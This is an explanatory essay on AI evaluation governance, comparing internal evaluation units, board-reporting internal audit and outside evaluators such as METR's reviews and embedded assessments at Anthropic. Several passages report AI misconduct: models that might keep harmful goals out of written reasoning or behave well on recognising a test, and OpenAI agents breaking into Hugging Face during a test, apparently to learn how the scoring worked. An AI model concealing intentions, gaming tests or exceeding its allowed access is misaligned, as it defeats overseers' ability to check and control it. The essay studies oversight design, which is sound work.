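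| What it missed or could not check | An error about how Anthropic had trained the model | Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models |

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) add in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both reviews raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. They largely agreed with the reviewers, though not on every concern, and thought more time and discussion would have settled some of the disagreements.

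METR's most important doubt was about Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 could not carry out a complex plan without revealing it. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on this text to notice bad intentions. METR replied that keeping quiet about a harmful goal may not be a complex task. Training could have taught the model not to write such thoughts down, in which case an absence of suspicious text would be weak evidence that it had no such goal.

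METR's second significant doubt followed from this. A model might recognise that it was being tested, not mention it, and behave well for that reason, so METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could trust its tests of the model's goals. The third doubt was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR pointed out that current systems could conceivably do either if no precautions were in place. It still accepted the overall conclusion, largely because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

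An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and Anthropic dealt with many of them before publication. Some of the minor issues were worth raising too. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily users can trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that the model has limited ability. METR considered this very little evidence, because a model can be easy to trick and still be capable.

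The two reviews differed most clearly on the error about training. METR had given Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model against writing down suspicious reasoning. Anthropic first replied that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been. In a passage quoted in *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, the report acknowledges "internal miscommunications" that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". Anthropic revised parts of the report and said it had moved away from this kind of training in its newer models.

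An internal team with access to all the authors' information had not brought to light a mistake that bore directly on one of the report's three main claims. Colleagues may be less likely than outsiders to question something that everyone in the company believes. But METR found the mistake by asking Anthropic to confirm a basic assumption in writing and then asking how it knew, and an internal unit could do the same. One error in one report is too little evidence to tell how much METR's independence helped and how much its checklist did.

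METR also had incomplete information. To check for misrepresentation, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

Neither review tested what happens when a critic threatens a launch, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and did not publish the report until October. Its policy also did not yet require such a report. The arrangement continued with a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) received a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review of it.

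### Shared money and shared beliefs

An internal evaluator works for the same chief executive as the building team and may own shares in the company. If she does, and delaying a launch would lower the share price, she loses money by recommending a delay. Narayanan's proposal doesn't address this conflict of interest, since it removes only the deploying team's targets.

But these interests are weaker, and some of them favour careful evaluation. The broadband company's product manager may lose a bonus this year if the assistant handles too few customers. An analyst in the risk department loses very little from a month's delay, and her shares would lose value if the assistant misled thousands of customers and a regulator fined the company. Shares can therefore make an evaluator more careful about harms that the company would pay for, but they give her no reason to worry about harms that fall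 entirely on other people. Those may be the harms that matter most to an AI developer concerned with catastrophes.

Shared beliefs are harder to deal with because evaluators do not feel them as pressure. People who join a company to make AI safe and believe in its plan may test the plan's details more readily than the plan itself. *Sleeper Agents* reported a striking result, but it was mainly a problem for anyone relying on ordinary safety training, and Anthropic was already investing in other methods, including the study of models' internal workings. Evidence that those methods fail would test the team's independence more.

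A company can reduce this problem by asking the unit to write its own case that the system is dangerous, and asking the building team to answer it. A reviewer who receives a finished argument for safety tends to check the risks it covers rather than look for others. The broadband company's unit might begin with the worst thing the assistant could plausibly tell a customer, whether or not the product team had a test for it.

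The Stress-Testing team also does research, and a team that spends its time on model organisms may come to favour them as evidence. Anthropic's pilot report used trials with model organisms to support its third claim. METR thought the report might have overstated the value of those trials, because the misbehaviour auditors caught was broad, common and easy to trigger, so catching it revealed little about whether the auditors would notice something subtler. Research also takes time that the team could spend on reviewing.

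There is still a good case for having one team do both the research and the review of safety arguments. The bank regulators' test requires a critic to be competent, and people who build deceptive models should be unusually good at spotting a weak argument that a model is not deceptive. Their research may also give the team the standing to be heard. A reasonable compromise would be to let the team keep its research but have someone else review any part of a safety argument that depends on it.

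### Access and influence

A separate unit can also fail because other teams don't share enough information with it. Crawford and Sobel's model, which earlier supported leaving decisions with the building team, shows how much this can matter. In the refund example, the product team always set the limit 0.1 too high, so its average squared error was 0.01. Suppose a separate unit shares some of the company's enthusiasm and aims 0.05 too high. If it knows only what the product team chooses to tell it, its average squared error is about 0.018, and the company would do better to let the product team decide.

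Now suppose the unit can read the assistant's records and run its own tests. Its bias adds 0.0025 to the squared error, so it does better than the team as long as its honest mistakes add less than 0.0075. That allows a typical mistake of almost 0.09 in either direction, a fairly generous margin. On these numbers, a separate unit improves the evaluation if it has this access and makes it worse if it doesn't.

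Access depends partly on contracts. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly bought an AI system under a licence forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school had experts in AI governance and a standing AI committee, but none of them could lawfully have evaluated the product. The parties removed the restriction only in last-minute negotiations. A company that buys its AI from a supplier would have to secure the right to test it before its evaluation unit could begin work.

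Access also takes time, even for insiders. Bowman said that the pilot report took about six months, most of it spent gathering information, and involved talking to hundreds of people. The authors found that a problem with file permissions, which nobody had been tracking, mattered to two or three of the nine routes to disaster. This supports giving someone a mandate to look across the whole company, since a product team testing its own product would have had little reason to check file permissions. The scale of the work also suggests that a unit of three people with a week before launch would find much less.

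A well-informed unit may still have no effect. In 2011, bank regulators addressed this by giving control staff authority over a model's use, but many companies will not want an evaluator who can stop a product. A weaker remedy is to make it embarrassing to ignore the evaluator. Anthropic published its internal team's review alongside the report, so any reader can compare the criticisms with what the company did about them. The broadband company could require its risk committee to answer each of the unit's findings in writing.

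Managers can withdraw these protections. A chief executive who is frustrated by the unit can cut its budget, move its leader or stop publishing its reviews. The PRA addresses this by having internal audit check whether a bank's validators have the experience, standing and incentives to give an unbiased opinion, and report its findings to the board.

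## The case for reporting to the board

An evaluation unit outside the team that builds the product still reports to an executive. At the broadband company, its head might report to the chief risk officer, who reports to the chief executive. The chief executive has promised investors that the assistant will cut costs. Every chain of managers ends with someone who wants the product released. Some people therefore argue that someone must check the evaluators and report to the board of directors, which can dismiss the chief executive.

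Events at OpenAI suggest that a warning can reach executives and go no further. In July 2026 the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, relays a New York Times report that staff concerns about model cybersecurity had gone unheeded months earlier. Executives had called for faster testing, and it went ahead without appropriate security checks. Someone with a separate reporting line to the board could have raised the concerns there without going through those executives, though the directors might have ignored them too.

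### What internal auditors check

Internal audit usually does this job. It checks whether the tests, thresholds and escalation rules work as managers claim, but it does not usually run the tests. An auditor at the broadband company would leave others to grade the assistant's conversations and decide whether it was ready for release. She would ask who last compared the judge model's grades with those of experienced staff, and whether the risk committee had ever held back a version that missed the pass mark. She might also trace one bad result to see how long it took to reach the chief operating officer. Her most useful finding could be that the product team is allowed to make the judge model's instructions more lenient after seeing a failing score.

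The auditor may repeat some tests to confirm the reported scores. But if she designed the release tests herself, she would later have to audit her own work.

Internal audit is protected mostly by giving directors decisions that managers would otherwise make. The board, often through an audit committee, approves the audit plan and budget, and it appoints and removes the chief audit executive, who runs the function. She reports her findings to the board and deals with management on daily administration, such as expenses and office space. A chief executive who dislikes a finding therefore can't respond by dismissing her or cutting her budget. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) adds that auditors should work apart from the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to a model's development or release.

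These rules leave managers some room to obstruct. A manager who handles daily administration can be slow to approve a new hire or to open an account on the system that holds the test records. Professional standards entitle auditors to unrestricted access to the records and people they need, but an auditor may have to complain to the board to get it.

### Schuett's argument for AI developers

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) applies this model to companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of them seemed to have an internal audit function at the time.

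He argues first that non-executive directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they seem to want to hear. Internal audit gives the board another source. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive reports how far the board can trust that assessment. She might tell the directors, for example, that its method is flawed.

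Schuett describes several ways a developer's evaluations could mislead its board, and what an auditor could do about each. The developer may never have tested for a dangerous ability, so the auditor would examine how it chooses its tests and find out what other developers run. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to real-world behaviour. The auditor could try to predict later results from early ones, which would give decision-makers some idea of how much to rely on them. The people who build a model often evaluate it during training and may play down a worrying result without realising it, so the auditor could sit in on their discussions and challenge their interpretation.

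He also suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test whether a model can deceive its evaluators, much as Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team does. This is the least convincing part of the proposal. A company needs someone to do that work, but an auditor who does it becomes one of the evaluators, and the board then needs someone else to judge the auditor's tests.

The case for reporting to the board is stronger when the task is to check whether a company keeps its own rules. Several developers have published safety frameworks in which they commit to pausing if their safeguards are inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, or to follow the framework only superficially. An auditor could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents. She could tell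 if the company had changed its threshold for a dangerous model the week after missing it, even without knowing what the right threshold was.

Internal audit could also receive complaints from staff. Schuett imagines an engineer who thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, but whose research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. An auditor outside the research lead's chain of command could take the matter to the board without sensitive information leaving the company. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical task for internal auditors.

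His evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where studies have associated it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. These results give only modest support for his proposal, because well-run companies may simply be more willing to pay for good auditors, and because fraud in the accounts is better understood than deception by an AI model.

### What Schuett concedes

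Schuett accepts that auditors would slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods and reported the serious ones to the board, which might have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He thinks such a delay could be in the company's own interest, and points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak support for his argument, because an auditor who checks risk procedures could easily miss a factual error in a demonstration.

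He also concedes that senior managers can capture the function. They often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, so he recommends outside evaluators as a complement. The board's control over appointments prevents the crudest pressure, but it does little to stop an auditor from softening a report because she hopes for a job in management.

The benefits also depend on able people, and few people know both AI and auditing. Schuett proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Recruiting from inside the company could bring in the necessary knowledge quickly, but Gomez and colleagues warn that a recruit from a safety team might audit controls she recently helped design. They recommend a cooling-off period.

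An incompetent audit function could be worse than none if directors relied on it. Schuett raises a related worry from criticism of external auditing, that being seen to have auditors may give a company legitimacy even when their work has little substance.

### Four design choices

Schuett did not specify how a developer would set up the audit function. Gomez and colleagues, writing for the AI Governance Taskforce at Arcadia Impact, examine four choices: what the auditors cover, who employs them, how often they carry out audits and what they may see.

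Auditors can examine a model, the systems around it or the people who make decisions about it. At the broadband company, they could check whether the judge's grades are right, whether an alert at 3 a.m. reaches someone who can switch off the assistant, or whether the risk committee follows its own threshold. Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous behaviour, but they are expensive and go out of date quickly as users find new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap and their findings last longer because committees change slowly, but they can miss a technical failure. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, yet it left a known vulnerability unpatched and attackers exploited it. Since other people already test the models, a small audit team would probably add most by checking systems and governance together.

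An in-house audit team knows the company's systems and can work inside its security perimeter, but outsiders may doubt its independence. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to closely guarded material, knows less about how the company works, and may also want to sell it consultancy. Gomez and colleagues think a mixed arrangement gives AI developers the most flexibility. An internal chief audit executive hires outside specialists for particular audits and can withhold the most sensitive evidence from them, though this takes more coordination and risks some confusion over who is responsible for a finding. The choice need not be permanent. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixed arrangement and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

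Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so roughly three releases would pass between annual audits. More frequent full audits would keep the findings current, but safety staff would spend more time answering auditors' questions. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks, about half the gap between releases, and gives only limited assurance. Automated checks can run continuously, but engineers have to build them and someone has to check them too. An annual audit is probably frequent enough for a committee's rules, but far too infrequent for a safeguard that users try to break every day.

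Policies and organisation charts show what a company intends to do. Interviews and incident records help auditors find out whether staff do it, and logs, test results and the model itself help them check whether the technical controls work. Each further level of access gives auditors better evidence but increases the harm a leak could do. The worst case is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Access can be partial. For example, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, studied scheming in two OpenAI models by reading their internal reasoning, with limits on how much it could read and for how long. Auditors who can't see the technical evidence should state in their report that they can give only limited assurance.

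### Commitments in Europe and the United States

Many frontier developers have signed the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and its Commitment 8 covers responsibility for systemic risk. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, a company must define, allocate and document responsibility for assessing how it identifies, prioritises, reduces, monitors and controls such risks. It must report the results to the management body responsible for oversight, such as the board, or to an equivalent. The company can choose how to organise the assessment and who carries it out, and it does not have to set up an internal audit department. The protection this gives depends on who receives the report, because directors who do not work for the company are more likely to act on bad news about a launch than a board dominated by executives.

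In the United States, the executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
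2. An internal team checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from the staff who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the participants as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The September reports had named xAI instead of SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out five deadlines, which the table below matches to the layers and to the Three Lines Model.

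| Layer | Deadline | Place in the Three Lines Model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Mostly first line |
| Internal team | Formed by 31 December 2026 | Third line if it answers to the board committee, second line if it answers to an executive |
| External auditor | Hired by 31 December 2026 | Outside the three lines |
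| Board committee | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | The governing body, which oversees the lines |

The internal team is the hardest to place because its role is described in two ways. Under the September accord, it checks other people's controls and reports to a board committee, which resembles internal audit. The White House's December statement instead describes a team and an auditor that will "monitor model safety", which is closer to running the controls. A company could perhaps meet the deadline by renaming a safety team that already reports to its head of research. None of the five deadlines covers who appoints the team's leader or sets its budget, although control over these decisions is what protects an internal auditor.

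The timetable is also odd because the companies are to hire their external auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. As Stan points out, the auditors also have no deadline for finishing. Starting early could help if the auditors expose gaps in the draft standards, but they should not write the standards themselves.

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. One could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree a scope so narrow that it excluded the main risks. Desai's own firm sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but she has identified a real gap. The accord is also voluntary.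 Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can also give some of these powers to a body outside both management and the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and in April 2026 it gained powers over external review.

Managers who control whether a review takes place and who conducts it can avoid an awkward review or pick a lenient reviewer. Anthropic itself arranged METR's review of its pilot sabotage report, and METR was a demanding critic, but a company under more pressure might have chosen differently. A trust's influence depends on its rights. If managers only have to consult the trustees about a reviewer, the managers still choose. Trustees have much more influence if they can order a review, select the reviewer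 and insist on access. Even then, they need someone inside the company to tell them what deserves a review, and a critical report does not by itself stop a release.

### Whether directors can use what they hear

A serious objection to all these arrangements is that directors lack the time and technical knowledge to use the reports well. Schuett argues that part-time directors need help, which also implies a limit to how much help they can absorb. He warns of "assurance fatigue" when a board receives too many separate reports from people who use different terms and thresholds, and he suggests combining the reports where possible. A combined report is easier to read but could hide a disagreement that the directors should know about.

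Directors can understand many important findings with little technical knowledge. If an auditor tells a director of the broadband company that the product team rewrote the judge's instructions two days before the release test, she can see a problem without understanding language models. She can ask who approved the change and how the assistant would have scored under the old instructions.

Other questions are much harder for a director to settle. Anthropic and METR disagreed over whether Claude Opus 4 could keep a harmful goal out of its written reasoning, and she can't resolve that by checking whether everyone followed the procedure. She could ask each side what evidence would change its mind, or hire her own adviser, but she would still have to rely on someone else's judgement.

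Crawford and Sobel's model gives a reason to think the choice of adviser still matters. In the refund example, the product team's bias of 0.1 left it only two credible messages. An adviser who wanted a limit 0.01 too high would have up to seven. An auditor whose job and pay depend on the board should have interests closer to the board's than a product manager does, so directors can rely on more detailed advice from her. However, the model assumes that the adviser knows the answer and that the directors understand her. A better reporting line will not fix the advice if auditors lack the necessary expertise.

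Directors may also want the release as much as the executives do, especially if they own shares. An independent committee reduces this problem. However, a board that acts can have less power than its legal rights suggest. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information and lied to them. After criticism from inside the company and a public outcry, Altman returned and several directors had to resign. An auditor's written findings might have helped the board explain its decision to employees and investors, though Schuett thinks it is hard to say whether internal auditors would have made any difference.

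## The case for outside evaluators

Directors, auditors and risk analysts are all part of the company whose products they judge, and most of them stand to lose something if its main product fails an evaluation. Advocates of outside evaluation think that, at a minimum, this disqualifies every internal owner from telling the public whether an AI system is safe.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its case on confidentiality. Many of the important details about a developer's safeguards are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret, so outsiders can't judge the safeguards from published documents alone and have to take the company's word for its test results. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given the record of that approach in other industries. They propose that auditors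 from other organisations see the confidential material and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

This argument applies even to a company with a good internal audit department, because internal auditors report to the directors, and customers or regulators may never learn what they found.

Brundage and colleagues also admit that outside audits currently fall short. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest, so even a good outside audit today depends a fair amount on trusting the company.

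Shayne Longpre's talk *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (2025) gives a reason that would hold even if every internal evaluator were impartial. Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, praised the companies' testing teams but said they could not cover everything that might go wrong. He estimated that about a billion people used general-purpose AI systems, in dozens of languages, and the testers probably weren't fluent in all of them. Outsiders include doctors, lawyers, journalists and ordinary users, who notice different faults. A debt adviser, for example, might be the first to realise that the broadband company's assistant misleads customers who are behind on their bills.

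Longpre wants a shared system through which anyone can report faults in AI systems, with legal protection and rewards for those who do. Software companies already pay for reports of security flaws, and Google paid $12 million in one year. But people who found other faults in AI systems tended to keep quiet, email one company or post on social media.

A company cannot hand-pick the users of such a system, so they are unusually independent, but they see very little of how the company works. The outsiders who see the most do so because the company gave them access, and much of the debate about outside evaluation is about how to make them independent too.

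### Which rights leave the company

Few advocates want to move all nine decision rights outside the organisation. The table shows roughly how an AI developer and an outside evaluator would divide them under the proposals by Brundage and colleagues and in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

| Decision right | Outside evaluator | Company |
|---|---|---|
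| Budget | Controls its own spending, though the money may come from the company | Funds its own tests |
| Staffing and appraisal | Hires and manages the evaluators | May vet them for security |
| Scope | Can follow up unexpected findings | Agrees the starting scope |
| Metrics | Defines its own | Keeps its own for internal tests |
| Release threshold | Can criticise it | Sets it, within the law |
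| Order of improvements | Recommends | Decides |
| Access | Can ask for more | Grants it, or gives reasons for refusing |
| Reporting and publication | Writes and publishes the report | Corrects factual errors and removes narrow kinds of sensitive information |
| Delay or stop | Can take concerns to the board | Decides |

Control of metrics is probably the most valuable right left to an outside evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, not only confirm the company's results on tests it chose. At the broadband company, an outside evaluator would pick her own conversations and write her own marking instructions, while the product team kept using its judge model for daily work. She could not hold back a release, so her influence would come mostly from what she published.

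### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded assessment gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting these evaluators see as much as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers do. The evaluators could then test internal systems directly, question the staff who run them, read incident reports, and check these sources against each other.

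On-site access matters most for risks that depend on how a developer uses AI internally, for example to write code or train new models. A company could build a copy of its systems for evaluators to test remotely, but the evaluators would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original. Working on site can also be safer for the company, because evaluators can use its laptops and sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

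Assessments can last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators finish an agreed set of tests, or run continuously. A fixed period is easy to plan for, but it may run out just as the evaluators find something interesting. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because developers change their internal systems so often that findings soon lose their value. Other industries already have this arrangement. At least two government inspectors are stationed at each American nuclear power plant, and the OCC keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Evaluators who stay for years may grow too close to the developer's staff, so colleagues who work elsewhere should periodically review their findings.

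If evaluators can't be present continuously, someone has to decide when they visit. A developer that chooses the date may invite them when it expects good results. A regular schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare. Visits after serious incidents or major changes focus effort where it is most useful, provided the developer reports those events. Unannounced visits give the best view of ordinary practice, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need security vetting and supervised access.

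Charnock and colleagues want both sides to agree on terms before work begins. The contract would cover access, security, conflicts of interest and legal protection, including a promise that the developer will not sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope. It might also stop an evaluator from moving straight to a job with the developer or one of its competitors. Such restrictions would make recruitment harder, since few people are qualified and some would avoid a job that limited their next one.

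The contract also determines what the public learns. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely embarrassing, and the evaluators would state whether any removal affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block the findings and disclose only that an assessment took place. This could persuade a nervous company to take part, but the public would be least likely to see the most important reports.

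They recommend making a senior safety employee accountable for the company's response, and escalating serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Eventually, some concerns would go to the government. This is much weaker than the system in American slaughterhouses, which may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present.

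### The 2026 engagements

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing some of the systems that monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It was a small, one-off exercise, and METR's account does not mention any assessment of how staff handled alerts from the monitoring systems.

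The second engagement followed the break-in at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent a small team to OpenAI in July and August to investigate the agents' behaviour. The team planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI agreed to extra visits to address gaps in early versions of their report. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They concluded that the models' main motives included understanding how the test's scoring worked.

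A larger arrangement began in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team. Boero (2026) puts the team at six people in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions but can require it to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

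This access soon revealed details missing from Anthropic's public documents. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

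Anthropic's public statement was accurate about the company's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

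### METR's October review

A few weeks earlier METR had reviewed another part of the same document, on misalignment, where an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the danger was low for several reasons, including that the company's models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from other kinds of misalignment.

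In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, much as METR had in 2025, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

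This is limited reassurance, because an argument based on a model's limited abilities gets weaker as models become more capable. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic might conclude that the safeguards had passed, even though the reviewers had placed little weight on the safeguards.

The reviewers also worked under fairly restrictive terms. They relied only on the company's internal report, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the broader access. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions. That counts in Anthropic's favour, though a reviewer who knows about a veto may write more cautiously without being asked.

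### How a developer keeps control

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers largely control what outside evaluations assess, who does them, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results.

Control over who does the work is the easiest kind to overlook, because a developer can choose a sympathetic evaluator without pressuring her. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting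 firm in METR's position would probably have to withdraw.

METR's reports make it hard to believe that these ties have silenced it. It found the training error in Anthropic's 2025 report and called the evidence in the 2026 report far from adequate. But the ties could still influence which questions METR thinks are worth asking, since friends who share a view of AI risk may also share its blind spots. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described its promise to host evaluators as a unilateral commitment, which a company can usually withdraw.

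Payment creates a more familiar conflict of interest. In September Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not yet exist.

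Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses deploy AI. As a customer, it would suffer if the product were dangerous, but it also gains when its clients trust AI. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developers they assess, a standard Accenture would struggle to meet. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it. Accenture may well pass that test because it is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people who run its evaluation business might worry more about losing Anthropic's work.

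Limits on access and time can weaken an evaluation even if the evaluator is free to speak. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports that developers have demanded very fast results and withheld details of their models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects and separates authority over a test's design from authority over what the test runs on, such as computers, funding and access to the model. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. At the broadband company, an outsider could write excellent questions but would still depend on the product team if only the team could put them to the assistant.

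Publication became a point of contention as soon as developers promised to let evaluators in. Kalkar and colleagues, citing a report by Soni, write that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of the arrangements that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September. The terms of METR's work that year varied a good deal:

- For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR did not need the companies' approval to publish. Except where the report noted it, nothing they had removed was important to its conclusions.
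- For the October review, Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether but removed nothing.
- For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether that evidence mattered.

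Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because the assessment concerned how quickly AI was speeding up AI research. The best evidence might help other companies speed up their own research, which people worried about the pace of AI have reason to avoid. Without that information, though, readers have to rely on METR's judgement where they previously relied on Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more independent than Anthropic, and it makes it more important who chooses and pays evaluators.

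Evaluators can at least show readers how a company's response affected their findings. In May, METR (2026) updated its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report to reflect changes it expected the company to make. It published both versions and explained the differences.

### Pooled funds, assignment and licences

Kalkar and colleagues want to separate the party that pays from the party that evaluates, without making taxpayers pay instead. A fund would collect the money and distribute it to qualified evaluators, perhaps through an intermediary. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing their next contract over a harsh report.

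A pooled fund helps much less if the company still chooses the evaluator. Suppose every broadband company with an AI assistant paid into a fund but could select anyone on an approved list. Evaluators with a reputation for leniency would get the most work, just as they might if the companies paid them directly. If the fund assigned evaluators instead, they would gain nothing by being lenient. Economists tried combining pooled payment with assignment for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Someone would still have to run the fund, and the companies paying into it would presumably want a say in who did.

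Licensing deals with a different weakness, that almost anyone can claim to be an AI evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues discuss "independent verification organisations", licensed bodies of experts that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. A separate oversight body would license these organisations and check that they still qualify. Brundage and colleagues similarly want an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators and deter dishonest ones, but it does little about the ordinary wish to please a client.

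Kalkar and colleagues list four American states that have passed laws on outside evaluation. Connecticut's law launched a pilot programme in which the state can select up to five verification organisations, and Virginia's lets a state commission study whether such organisations would be feasible and useful. The laws in Illinois and California take quite different approaches:

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 |
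|---|---|---|
| Passed | July 2026 | September 2026 |
| Who must act | Large frontier AI developers | Organisations that want the state's designation as independent verification organisations |
| Requirement | An independent third-party audit every year | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods |
| Date | From 2028 | Designation by 2028 |
| Does a developer have to be evaluated? | Yes | No |

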